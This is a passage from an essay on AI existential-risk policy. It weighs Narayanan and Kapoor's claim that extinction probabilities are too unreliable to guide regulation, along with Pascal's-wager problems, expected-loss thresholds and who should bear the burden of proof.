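These calculations assume that governments may act on whatever probability seems best to them. Narayanan and Kapoor deny this in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They argue that the state in a liberal democracy should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Officials who act on a forecast have to be able to explain it to the public, so the forecaster has to give them an explanation. This matters most when a policy imposes large burdens that fall much more heavily on some people than on others. Their example is a limit on the open release of AI models, which would deprive companies and users of benefits they have now because of a danger that may never arise.

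Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that policymakers learn much from the numbers. They think experts turn vague fears into precise-looking numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears. When Lina Khan chaired the Federal Trade Commission, she called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor say this is about a thousand times higher than the level they would call optimistic, which would put that level near 0.015 percent, not far from the running example.

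Their other worry is Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a tiny chance of eternal punishment outweighs any drawback of believing. Some people regard extinction as almost infinitely bad, since it would prevent the lives of everyone who might be born later. The threshold K / (r × L) in the formula above shrinks towards zero as the loss L grows. If the loss is infinite, any measure is worth taking, whatever it costs, as long as the probability isn't exactly zero. But a measure might also have a tiny chance of causing extinction. Taking it and not taking it would then both carry an infinite expected loss, so the reasoning couldn't help anyone choose between them.

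A very large finite loss causes a milder form of the same trouble. If we count future generations and put the loss at 10,000 times $100 trillion, the trillion-dollar measure is worth its cost whenever the probability is above 0.0002 percent. Nobody has a method that can tell 0.0002 percent from a tenth of that. The larger the loss someone assumes, the more their decision depends on probabilities too small for anyone to estimate. But the billion-dollar measure is worth its cost even without counting future generations, if the loss is about one year's output and the probability is above 0.002 percent.

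Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a range of risk estimates and are helpful on balance even if the risk is negligible. They reject restrictions on AI development as unnecessary and likely to increase the risk. One reader replied that if nobody can justify a probability of catastrophe, it is hard to see how anyone can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary or would make things worse. The claim that restrictions would likely increase the risk is itself a forecast about AI and existential risk, and Narayanan and Kapoor leave the argument for it to a later essay.

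Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of evidence on people who want to restrict others' freedom. This is a serious point about political authority, and the reader's reply doesn't remove it. But they treat building powerful AI as something that mainly concerns the people who build and use it. If a system could harm everyone, allowing it also imposes a risk on people who never agreed to it, and they could reasonably reject the belief that it is safe. Governments make a company show that a nuclear reactor is safe enough before running it, rather than making the neighbors prove that it will melt down. So which side has to justify its estimate depends partly on whether AI development is more like publishing software or running a reactor, and people disagree about that too.

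The same reader also asked whether policies should do more good than harm both if the risk is high and if it is negligible. The billion-dollar measure does so in both cases. But if the risk is 10 percent and a government does nothing else, a 5 percent risk remains, with an expected loss of $5 trillion.
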